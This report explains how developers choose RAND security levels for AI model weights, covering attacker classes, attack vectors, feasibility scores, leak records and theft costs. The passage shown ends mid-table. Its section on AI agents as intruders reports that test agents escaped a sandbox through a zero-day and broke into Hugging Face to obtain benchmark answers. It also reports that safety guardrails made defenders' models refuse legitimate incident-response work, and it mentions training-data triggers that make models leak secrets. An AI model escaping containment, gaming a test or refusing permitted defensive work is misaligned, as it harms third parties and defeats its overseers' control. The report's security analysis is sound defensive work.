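# Choosing a security level for AI model weights when the threat is uncertain

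## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of an architecture, which is its design, and weights, a very long list of numbers that fills in the design. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other data through it and adjusts the weights slightly at each step until the model's answers are good enough. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored on disk as ordinary files, so anyone who can read them can also copy them.

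Every developer that keeps its model weights private has to decide how strongly to protect them. Developers usually frame this decision with a five-level scale from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defined the levels, the classes of attacker they are based on, and the routes by which an attacker might reach the weights.

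### Why a copy is enough, and why weights are worth guarding

Developing a leading model takes data, expertise and a lot of money. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip all of this and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. A competent thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and in 2024 the computing power cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

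The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that sells access over the internet sees every request and can refuse it or close the account. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can run the model without limits or monitoring, or train it further for their own purposes. The developer cannot recall a leaked file. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

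Weights are nonetheless easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, mainly because they are so large. A leading model's files run to terabytes, and copying one terabyte out of a network at a megabyte per second takes about eleven and a half days, which gives defenders time to notice. Most staff who work with a model also need only its outputs, not the full files, so the developer can give them access through a narrow software interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

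The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers have to know it. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Ideas, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make models better, are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds them scattered across code, documents, conversations and memories. Participants in its expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which current language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

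A stolen idea can be more valuable than stolen weights in the long run, since it applies to every later model. But using the idea requires computing power, data and engineers, while a stolen weight file works immediately. More people could therefore benefit from stealing weights, which matters when choosing a security level.

Model weights are harder to guard than the size of the files suggests. The developer cannot simply lock them in a vault, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours. Nevo and colleagues list five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on the premises of another organisation. Copies also spread. In *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at some AI companies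 still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, but expects this to decline. Open-weight models do not need this protection, because the developer has published their weights for anyone to download.

### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues grade attacks by what they call operational capacity, or OC. Each class has an upper bound in people, time and money.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
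|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; the insider has much smaller means but real access |
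| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state resources |

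The names in the first column are only examples, and the figures take precedence over them. Each class includes the abilities of all the classes below it. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

The table ranks operations rather than the actors behind them. A skilled criminal group that indiscriminately attacks thousands of companies counts as OC2, but the same group counts as OC3 when it spends months on one of them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service therefore has to estimate how highly that service prioritizes it as a target, which is harder than judging whether the service is interested in AI.

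OC3 is unusual among the classes because it groups a team of ten outside professionals with a single employee who works with the model every day but may have no hacking skill. Nevo and colleagues put them together because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The budgets cover the specific operation and exclude what the attacker already owns. An intelligence agency with a stock of unpublished software flaws pays little extra to use one more, so its $10 million goes much further than a newcomer's. The classes also describe foreign attackers who want to stay hidden. A developer whose own government is willing to use state power against domestic companies has a much harder task than the table shows.

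### The ways in

An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues found 38 and sorted them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Using a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving away a password |
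| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Planting a backdoor in an encryption algorithm |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Sending the model a prompt that causes its server to execute the attacker's code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reconstructing data from the signals that equipment gives off |
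| Unauthorized physical access to systems | 7 | Plugging in a rigged device |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside software that the developer builds into its own code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most people would think of only the first four categories, which contain 15 vectors, as hacking. In distillation, one of the AI-specific vectors, the attacker copies some of the target model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without using the weight files.

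The attack vectors on the list range from everyday trickery to a military takeover of the site, but the list is less speculative than some of them sound. A vector generally had to meet one of three tests: public evidence showed that someone had used it successfully, most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. Some of the tools are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device sold for $180 in 2024.

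The most important fact for choosing a level is that many of these routes are independent. Heavy spending on defences against malicious code does not protect a developer from a bribed engineer, and an attacker can steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server however well everything else is defended. Nevo and colleagues conclude that in most cases weakness to a single vector can compromise an organisation's security. A system is thus about as secure as its worst-defended route, and an average over the nine categories would be misleading.

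### Five security levels

Each security level, or SL, takes its meaning from the attacker of the same number:

- SL1 is a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1), such as those of a hobbyist hacker.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, in which the attacker makes a moderate effort or has no particular target (OC2). An example is a professional hacker who works alone.
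- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3), for instance a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4). Here the typical attacker is a state-sponsored hacking group on an ordinary assignment.
- SL5 is a system of which one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5). The attacker is one of the most capable states, and the theft is among the few operations it cares about most.

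The definitions don't guarantee that an attack will fail at any level. SL2 and SL4 cover only "most" operations of their class, and SL5 is defined by what someone could plausibly claim a system can do, a weaker standard than what it can likely do. The definitions also have gaps that the level numbers don't show. SL2 leaves out insiders entirely, although Nevo and colleagues regard them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

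These definitions specify which attackers should fail to get the weights, but not which security measures would stop them. Nevo and colleagues therefore drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of concrete measures that they estimate to be the minimum for meeting the level's goal. The lists are cumulative, starting with basic measures such as multifactor authentication at SL1 and extending to a completely isolated network for the weights at SL5.

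Experts judged how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker. Each security measure then went into the lowest level whose attacker could realistically use the vector it counters. For example, the experts thought bribery was beyond the means of OC1 and OC2 but well within those of OC3, and a programme against insider threats first appears in the SL3 list. The lists were adjusted after further rounds of consultation, so they reflect judgement as well as this rule.

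A developer can therefore implement every item on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal group that finds a route the list doesn't cover or the developer failed to close properly. Another developer may stop such groups with measures that aren't on any list. When a company says it is "at SL3", it may mean that it could keep out an OC3 attacker, which is what outsiders care about, or that it has implemented the benchmark, which is much easier to check.

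In the report, RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in the accompanying press release RAND (2024) called them guidelines rather than requirements. Nevo and colleagues thought that a framework that leaves everything to the individual organisation can produce a system that follows the instructions and is still insecure, while one that prescribes too much draws attention away from the organisation's own weak spots. They leaned towards prescription because a theft could harm people far outside the company, but offered the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams to adapt.

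The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators, has since begun turning RAND's SL5 into a standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adopts RAND's definition, including the attacker with a billion-dollar budget, and sets out detailed controls as additions to an existing US government catalogue. It goes beyond RAND's definition by covering a developer's research and software as well as its weights, and sabotage as well as theft, so a company could meet RAND's definition of SL5 and still fall short of the draft.

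### How far to trust the scale

Most of the content of the levels comes from interviews with experts. The 2024 report gives their number as 32 in its methodology chapter and 31 in its conclusion, without explaining the difference. According to the methodology chapter, six worked on information security in national security agencies, six were prominent figures from the security industry, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models), four were independent specialists who had previously worked at such companies, and two were experts on insider threats. The 18 with a background at AI developers know the systems first-hand, but their current or former employers would have to pay for the security measures listed.

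The experts estimated feasibility, saw the provisional results, and in some cases debated them at in-person workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Nevo and colleagues combined the answers into what they call a "center of mass" of opinion and stress that no expert necessarily agrees with all of it.

The experts mostly agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details of the SL3 list. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more basic. Some thought the SL3 list was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lists for the lower levels can therefore serve as a fairly settled description of good practice, but those for SL4 and SL5 are better read as informed proposals.

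### Similar labels

In their 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a parallel scale for ideas, called insight security levels (ISLs), and renamed the original levels WSLs, for weights. A developer might aim for WSL4 but stay at ISL2 if it believes that spies are more interested in its weights than in its methods.

People more often confuse RAND's levels with the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, uses ASLs to grade the whole set of safeguards around a model, including protection against theft and measures to stop ordinary customers from misusing it. An ASL is based on what the model can do, while an SL is based on who is trying to steal it. Anthropic's rules for ASL-3 contain security requirements, but the shared number doesn't mean they match RAND's SL3. The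 names are easy to mix up, and even the speaker in *Security* calls RAND's scale the "AI security levels".

### What a developer has to decide

RAND's scale indicates roughly what it takes to keep a given model from a given class of attacker. Nevo and colleagues leave others to judge whether a developer should aim for that, and they note a lively debate over how much protection different models need, if any. The developer's decision covers the level, the model, the date and the cost.

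A security level applies to a single model rather than a whole company. Nevo and colleagues name three considerations for choosing it: what the model can do, whether those abilities could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere. Because the third changes over time, a model that needed strong protection at release may need much less once rivals have published equivalents, while the same company's newest model needs more.

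A developer may have to start work on a higher security level before it knows whether it will need it, because it cannot reach the higher levels at short notice. In their 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues estimated that AI companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five. The SL5 Task Force, which wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, began with the items that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

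Besides costing money, the measures at SL4 and above begin to change how people work, including who may access a model, from where, and how quickly. The experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of both the benefits and the drawbacks varied widely.

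## Estimating who might attack and how capable they are

A developer choosing a security level has to estimate how likely anyone is to try to steal its weights, and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The most detailed public source on the chance of success is a table in which Nevo and colleagues scored all 38 attack vectors for each of the five classes of attacker. The scores don't cover how often attackers try, so a developer has to judge that from known incidents and from what criminals and governments seem to want.

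### What a feasibility score measures

Scores run from 1 to 5, and each stands for a range of probabilities. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. The figure applies to a single operation against a single company. A few of the 38 rows show how differently the classes fare:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
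|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a known flaw in software the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding an existing flaw in the machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
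| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When RAND announced the study, it used the example of a flaw in the machine-learning software, the programs and libraries a developer uses to train and run its models. The study estimates that an amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw. The chance is 20–40% for a professional working alone, 60–80% for criminal syndicates and ordinary state operations, and more than 80% for the most capable state.

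Nevo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps had to follow, so these percentages are not the chance of losing the weights. For example, exploiting a flaw to run code on an employee's laptop would count only if it got the attacker closer to the weights. They also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only widely available protections, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. Where a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had it. A developer with SL3 defences should therefore expect most attackers to do worse than the table suggests.

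Each score accounts for whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk. Being able to exploit a weakness includes being able to carry out any attacks that must come first, so multiplying the scores of several vectors to get the probability of a complete theft would count some of the difficulty more than once. For a mixed class such as OC3, the score describes whichever member is best at that attack, so the OC3 column may combine the skill of a hacking group with the access of an employee. Few real attackers have both.

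The experts received these definitions during the discussions and rounds of feedback, and Nevo and colleagues encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or comments, so the published figures are rounded judgements. Nevo and colleagues disregarded a score if known cases directly contradicted it, for instance if an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times. The rule is sensible, but it mostly raises scores, because a known attack can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but it is hard to imagine an incident that would disprove a claim that it is easy.

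Counting the entries in the table by class shows where the attackers' abilities change most:

| Class | Vectors scored above 1 | Vectors scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

A lone professional (OC2) has a more than 60% chance of succeeding with only two vectors, tricking staff and exploiting software that the company failed to update. A syndicate or an insider (OC3) has that chance with 13. Deciding whether a likely attacker belongs in OC2 or OC3 is therefore one of the most consequential judgements a developer makes. Nine vectors, including armed break-ins and planting a spy as a job candidate, score 1 for all three lower classes and higher for states. Nevo and colleagues put this number at eight in one chapter and at about a dozen in their summary, so the figures are approximate.

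### How repeated attempts add up

A score describes one operation, but a valuable target attracts many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For ten attempts at 10% each, this gives 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Ten per cent is the middle of the range that a score of 1 covers. Within that range, ten attempts at 1% each have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and ten at 20% each have about an 89% chance. A score of 1 can therefore describe a remote danger or a likely loss, depending on the true probability of success and how many people try.

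Nevo and colleagues point out that many attempts raise the overall risk, but their rule for building the benchmarks does not account for this. It first counts an attack as realistic for a class of attackers only if its score is above 1. An attack that works for 15% of lone hackers therefore gets no countermeasure at SL2, although there is about an 80% chance that at least one of ten independent lone hackers would succeed.

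Real attempts are not independent, mainly because they face the same target. Suppose one company in ten has a flaw that any attacker can find and use. One attempt on a randomly chosen company then has a 10% chance of success. Ten attempts on that company also have a 10% chance of at least one success, because they all succeed or all fail. If instead half of all companies are immune and each attempt on the other half has an independent 20% chance of success, the average is still 10%, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen company have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

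If n attempts share an unknown chance of success p and are otherwise independent, putting the average value of p into 1 − (1 − p)^n gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one succeeds. The curve flattens as p rises, so averaging the formula's results over several possible values of p gives a lower figure than using their average. This applies directly to RAND's scores because they include the chance that the weakness exists at all.

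Other kinds of dependence raise the risk. Attackers sell each other tools and stolen passwords, and they can learn from earlier failed attempts where not to look. The developer also installs new software and hires new people, so an attack that failed in March may work in June. But a developer that notices an attempt can fix the weakness it targeted. The 65% figure is a reasonable first guess for ten attempts spread over a long period against a changing system. For ten similar attempts in the same week, the true figure is probably much nearer 10%.

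### Why the experts disagreed about states

The experts whom RAND (2024) interviewed agreed much more about weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about stronger ones (OC4 and OC5). They also broadly agreed about ordinary hacking, such as malicious code and stolen credentials, but gave very different answers about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks, spies and wiretaps. Their opinions varied especially on large stockpiles of zero-days and on side-channel attacks, which reconstruct data from the signals that equipment gives off. Most agreed that nobody could yet estimate the feasibility of AI-specific attacks well.

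They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort to guard against. This matters even for a developer that thinks it is too small to interest a syndicate or a government, since every company with employees has potential insiders.

Secrecy probably explains part of the disagreement about states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also noticed that even some senior security experts did not know about certain offensive tools or thought them infeasible. An average of estimates from people with and without this knowledge may therefore be too low. But people who spend their careers on state attacks may overestimate how often a government would use its best tools on a company, and outsiders can't check who is right.

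Detected attacks are a poor sample for estimating who might attack and how capable they are. Skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time, often working for a state, are called "advanced persistent threats", and most go undiscovered for years. An analyst who counts only known operations will therefore tend to miss the recent and well-hidden ones, and so will underestimate how often states attack and what they can do.

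RAND had to rely on scattered disclosures for a sense of the true scale of state hacking. According to documents that the *Washington Post* reported on in 2013, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. An FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The US figure shows that a leading state ran hundreds of operations in a year without the public knowing. But those operations had to cover every target in the world that the agencies cared about, so a company would have had to matter a great deal to be among them.

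People often estimate whether an attack is feasible from its price, for example by assuming that a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND considers this misleading for states, which reuse tools they already have. If an agency spends $5 million on tools and uses them in 50 operations, each operation costs $100,000 on average, but the fifty-first costs little more than the operators' time.

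Once an agency has a tool that exploits a software flaw unknown to the vendor, the main drawback of using it is the risk of exposure. If a defender discovers the flaw and the vendor fixes it, the agency loses the tool against all its other targets too. A developer that wants to know whether a state would use such a tool on it should therefore ask what else the state needs the tool for, because the flaw's market price is a poor guide.

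### The record of leaks and thefts

Nevo and colleagues cite two leaks, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither required a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with early customers, before copies appeared online. These cases show how quickly a developer can lose control of weights after sharing copies, but they are weak evidence about hackers.

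According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by international experts, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. It mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

The absence of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Suppose a developer starts with a 30% estimate that criminals have stolen some leading model's weights, and the same estimate for a state. Criminals want money and would probably try to sell the weights or extort the owner, so assume their theft would have had an 80% chance of becoming public. A state would keep quiet, so assume 10%. If no theft becomes public, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate for criminals to about 8%, but the estimate for states only to about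 28%. The inputs are invented, but the contrast holds whenever thefts by criminals are much more likely to become public than thefts by states.

Even if every theft became public, the record would be too short to establish how likely theft is. If five developers had each held weights worth stealing for three years, a theft risk of 18% per developer per year would still leave a 5% chance of no thefts. The absence of known thefts may also reflect a lack of interest, since someone who wants a capable model can download an open-weight one or imitate a closed one through distillation.

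Model weights turned up in a breach at Fireworks AI in the autumn of 2026. The Californian company gives more than 10,000 business customers access to AI models, mainly open-weight ones. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that the company discovered one intrusion on 6 October and that investigators traced it to a well-known criminal group that was after money. The group took account and billing information as well as "secrets", the passwords and keys that people or programs use to identify themselves to a system. Another intrusion began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruders used it to reach those machines and run their own program there.

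Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what the intruders reached. Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) and the business magazine Inc. Russia specifically mention model weights. The intruders in the earlier breach had also reached partially created AI models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

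Fireworks is hard to classify. It mostly runs open-weight models that are already public, so the sensitive weights would be the versions that customers had trained further on their own data. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the weights of a leading developer's newest model were involved. But the case shows that criminals who break into an AI company can gain access to weights even if they only want money.

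A break-in at one company can expose others. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key. According to Inc. Russia, an attacker obtained that key and then used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. A developer that sends its weights to outside companies therefore has to include anyone who might attack those companies in its own estimate.

Criminals have a strong interest in AI models, but they often don't need the weights. Greig describes a warning from Google's security teams about "LLMjacking", in which hackers hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before they cut off the intruders. A stolen access token lets a criminal use a strong model without copying terabytes of data or finding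 the hardware to run it. This is a reason to expect criminals to steal weights less often than their skills would allow. That reason doesn't apply to buyers who want a model without its safeguards, because hijacked access still goes through the developer's filters.

### AI agents as intruders

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion into its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the entire attack was run by an autonomous AI agent system, meaning software in which an AI model plans and carries out a long series of steps by itself. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

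O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that the agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* gives the company's explanation. OpenAI had been testing several models, including an unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated except for one narrow connection for installing software packages. The agents found a zero-day in the software behind that connection, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the solutions to the test.

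The intrusion went well beyond one database. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and accessed hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Fortune (2026) confirmed that they also exploited a security gap in code that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal Labs. Modal's technology chief said the company's own systems had no flaw.

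No human decided to attack Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it were only after test answers, according to another report in Fortune (2026). Developers normally estimate threats by asking who would want their weights and what means those people have, and that approach would have missed this attack. A company can become a target simply because it holds something useful for a task an agent is working on elsewhere.

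The attack also began inside a developer's own network. Few human attackers have both an insider's access and a professional's hacking skill, but an agent that works on a developer's systems can have both. These agents were not after weights, and the accounts give no sign that they took any. But a developer that lets capable agents work near its weights has to count them as possible insider threats.

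Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had described two milder versions of this problem. A coding assistant that can read much of a company's code may show staff information they aren't allowed to see. An outsider could also plant material in the training data so that the model leaks secrets when given a certain trigger. Security staff at leading AI companies told them that both were growing concerns.

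AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. According to Fortune, its team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety guardrails made them refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Safeguards against misuse can therefore hinder a company under attack, while the attacker may be using a model without them.

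### Is an attacker who was OC2 in 2024 still OC2?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged in 2026, so OC2 is still defined by what a lone professional can do. If a lone hacker with AI agents can do what used to take ten professionals several months, the operation now belongs in OC3, even though one person runs it on a small budget.

The best evidence that attackers' capabilities are shifting concerns zero-days. In 2024, the experts gave OC2 a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting one, and OC3 a 60–80% chance. OpenAI's agents found and exploited one while escaping an environment meant to contain them. Nevo and colleagues had not included the search for zero-days among the seven vectors they marked as likely to change very rapidly, which were social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI.

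Scores for software supply-chain attacks, which tamper with outside software that a developer builds into its own code, have also changed. Amateurs (OC1) scored 1 on this vector in 2024, but experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 judged such attacks feasible even for this group. The 2025 study is about stealing ideas rather than weights, though, and the researchers converted the experts' yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. The higher rating may therefore come from the method as much as from any change in attackers.

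Money limits a lone attacker less than it used to. A hacker who hijacks someone else's account can use more than $100,000 worth of AI in a day at the victim's expense, which is ten times the entire budget of an OC2 operation.

Lone hackers may not yet be able to match a syndicate. OpenAI's agents included an unreleased model, and the company had deliberately reduced their refusals. Ordinary customers have neither advantage. Open-weight models have fewer such limits, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they are on average less capable than closed ones. The size of the remaining gap is unclear, and the open model that Hugging Face used during the attack was evidently good enough for skilled security work.

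AI also helps attackers more with some routes than with others. Fourteen vectors score 1 for OC2 and higher for OC3. Several are software problems, such as code flaws in the system that controls access. Others, such as bribery and physical access to a device, need someone on site or in a position of trust. A lone hacker with good AI tools may therefore be OC3 against a developer's software but still OC2 against its people and buildings. A developer that only wants to keep out lone hackers would then need the software measures from the SL3 list, such as very frequent updates and narrow interfaces to the weights, but could skip the searches of its premises.

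For states, AI agents may increase the number of operations more than the skill behind them. An OC5 operation already has a more than 80% chance of succeeding with 20 of the 38 attack vectors, so better tools can add little there. But if agents take over work that used to need trained staff, a state could run many more operations and might target companies that were once too low on its list. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that two of the most obvious targets are still at or below SL3.

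## What a stolen model costs, and who bears the loss

After a thief copies a model's weights, the developer still has them and can go on selling access, so the cost of training is a poor measure of the loss. The developer loses some of the profit it expected from being the only one with the model. Other people may lose much more, because someone can use the copy to attack them, or a rival state can use it to catch up with their country.

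### The developer's own loss

A developer can charge more while nobody else offers an equally good model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares closed and open-weight models on hacking tasks, and some of its prices give a rough idea of this premium. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost 28 cents.

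A rival with a stolen model could undercut the developer in the same way, since it would only have to cover the cost of running the model. But these are advertised prices, and part of the difference probably comes from model size rather than developers' profits.

Few companies could sell a stolen model openly, because the developer would sue and business customers would stay away. The developer would lose sales mostly in countries where it can't enforce its rights, and it may not sell there anyway. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company did not offer commercial access to Claude in China. Anthropic would therefore lose few existing customers to a copy of Claude that stayed in China, although the copy could help Chinese companies compete elsewhere.

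### The loss to everyone else

A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a stolen copy, so the main protection left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. According to AISI, anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

The victims of an attack bear the loss, whether or not they have ever dealt with the model's developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a recent example in *Open-weight models*, a list of findings. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so users had no protection.

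GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so an attacker could do this without stealing anything. The public loss from a theft is only the additional harm that the stolen model makes possible. This harm can still be large if the model is much better at hacking than any model people can download. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, for example by using the best closed models to find flaws in their own systems. A theft takes this time away, and if nobody notices the theft, defenders don't know they have to hurry.

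The effect on competition between states is harder to value. Anthropic argues that foreign companies that copy American models by training on their outputs (distillation) can pass the models' abilities on to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. It also argues that this copying weakens US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Both arguments apply at least as well to stolen weights, because the thief gets the finished model.

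Export controls would still limit what a state could do with a stolen model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A state that stole a model would get the result of that spending but none of the chips. It could use the model for selected intelligence work, but would struggle to offer it to millions of people or run huge numbers of AI agents.

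### Why a company that counts only its own loss protects too little

Suppose a security measure costs C a year and lowers the yearly probability of theft by d. If a theft would cost the developer L and everyone else E, the measure pays for itself

- for the developer, if d × L is greater than C
- for society as a whole, if d × (L + E) is greater than C

A developer that counts only its own losses from theft will spend too little on security whenever others bear part of the loss. It will reject any measure that costs more than it saves the developer, even if the measure saves society more than it costs. For example, a hypothetical measure might cost $20 million a year and lower the yearly probability of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $200 million and others $600 million, the measure would save the developer an average of $10 million a year and society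 as a whole $40 million. The developer would reject it, although it is worth twice its cost to society.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion in *AI Security Priorities*, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They recommend public investment in measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially". Several authors have an interest in this advice because they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclose that the company may benefit financially.

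The gap between private and public loss narrows if the developer has to pay for some of the harm through lawsuits, fines or lost government contracts. The developer's loss can also exceed society's, because part of it is a transfer to people who get the model more cheaply. AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models, such as running them privately and doing safety research that requires the weights. If a model has no dangerous abilities but earns a lot of money, its developer may spend more on protecting it than society would want.

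Better security at one company can also push thieves towards another. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* summarizes Anthropic's recent account of a similar shift in distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another developer. If thieves of weights behave the same way, better security at one company protects that company fully but the public only partly. The public benefits most when every developer with a comparable model improves its security.

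### What different thieves want and need

Since the public record of weight thefts is so thin, any comparison of thieves has to start from their incentives.

| Thief | Likely use | What the thief needs | Main losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Threatens to publish the weights | Proof of having the files | The developer |
| Seller | Sells copies to rivals, criminals or states | Buyers who can run the model | The developer, and the buyers' targets |
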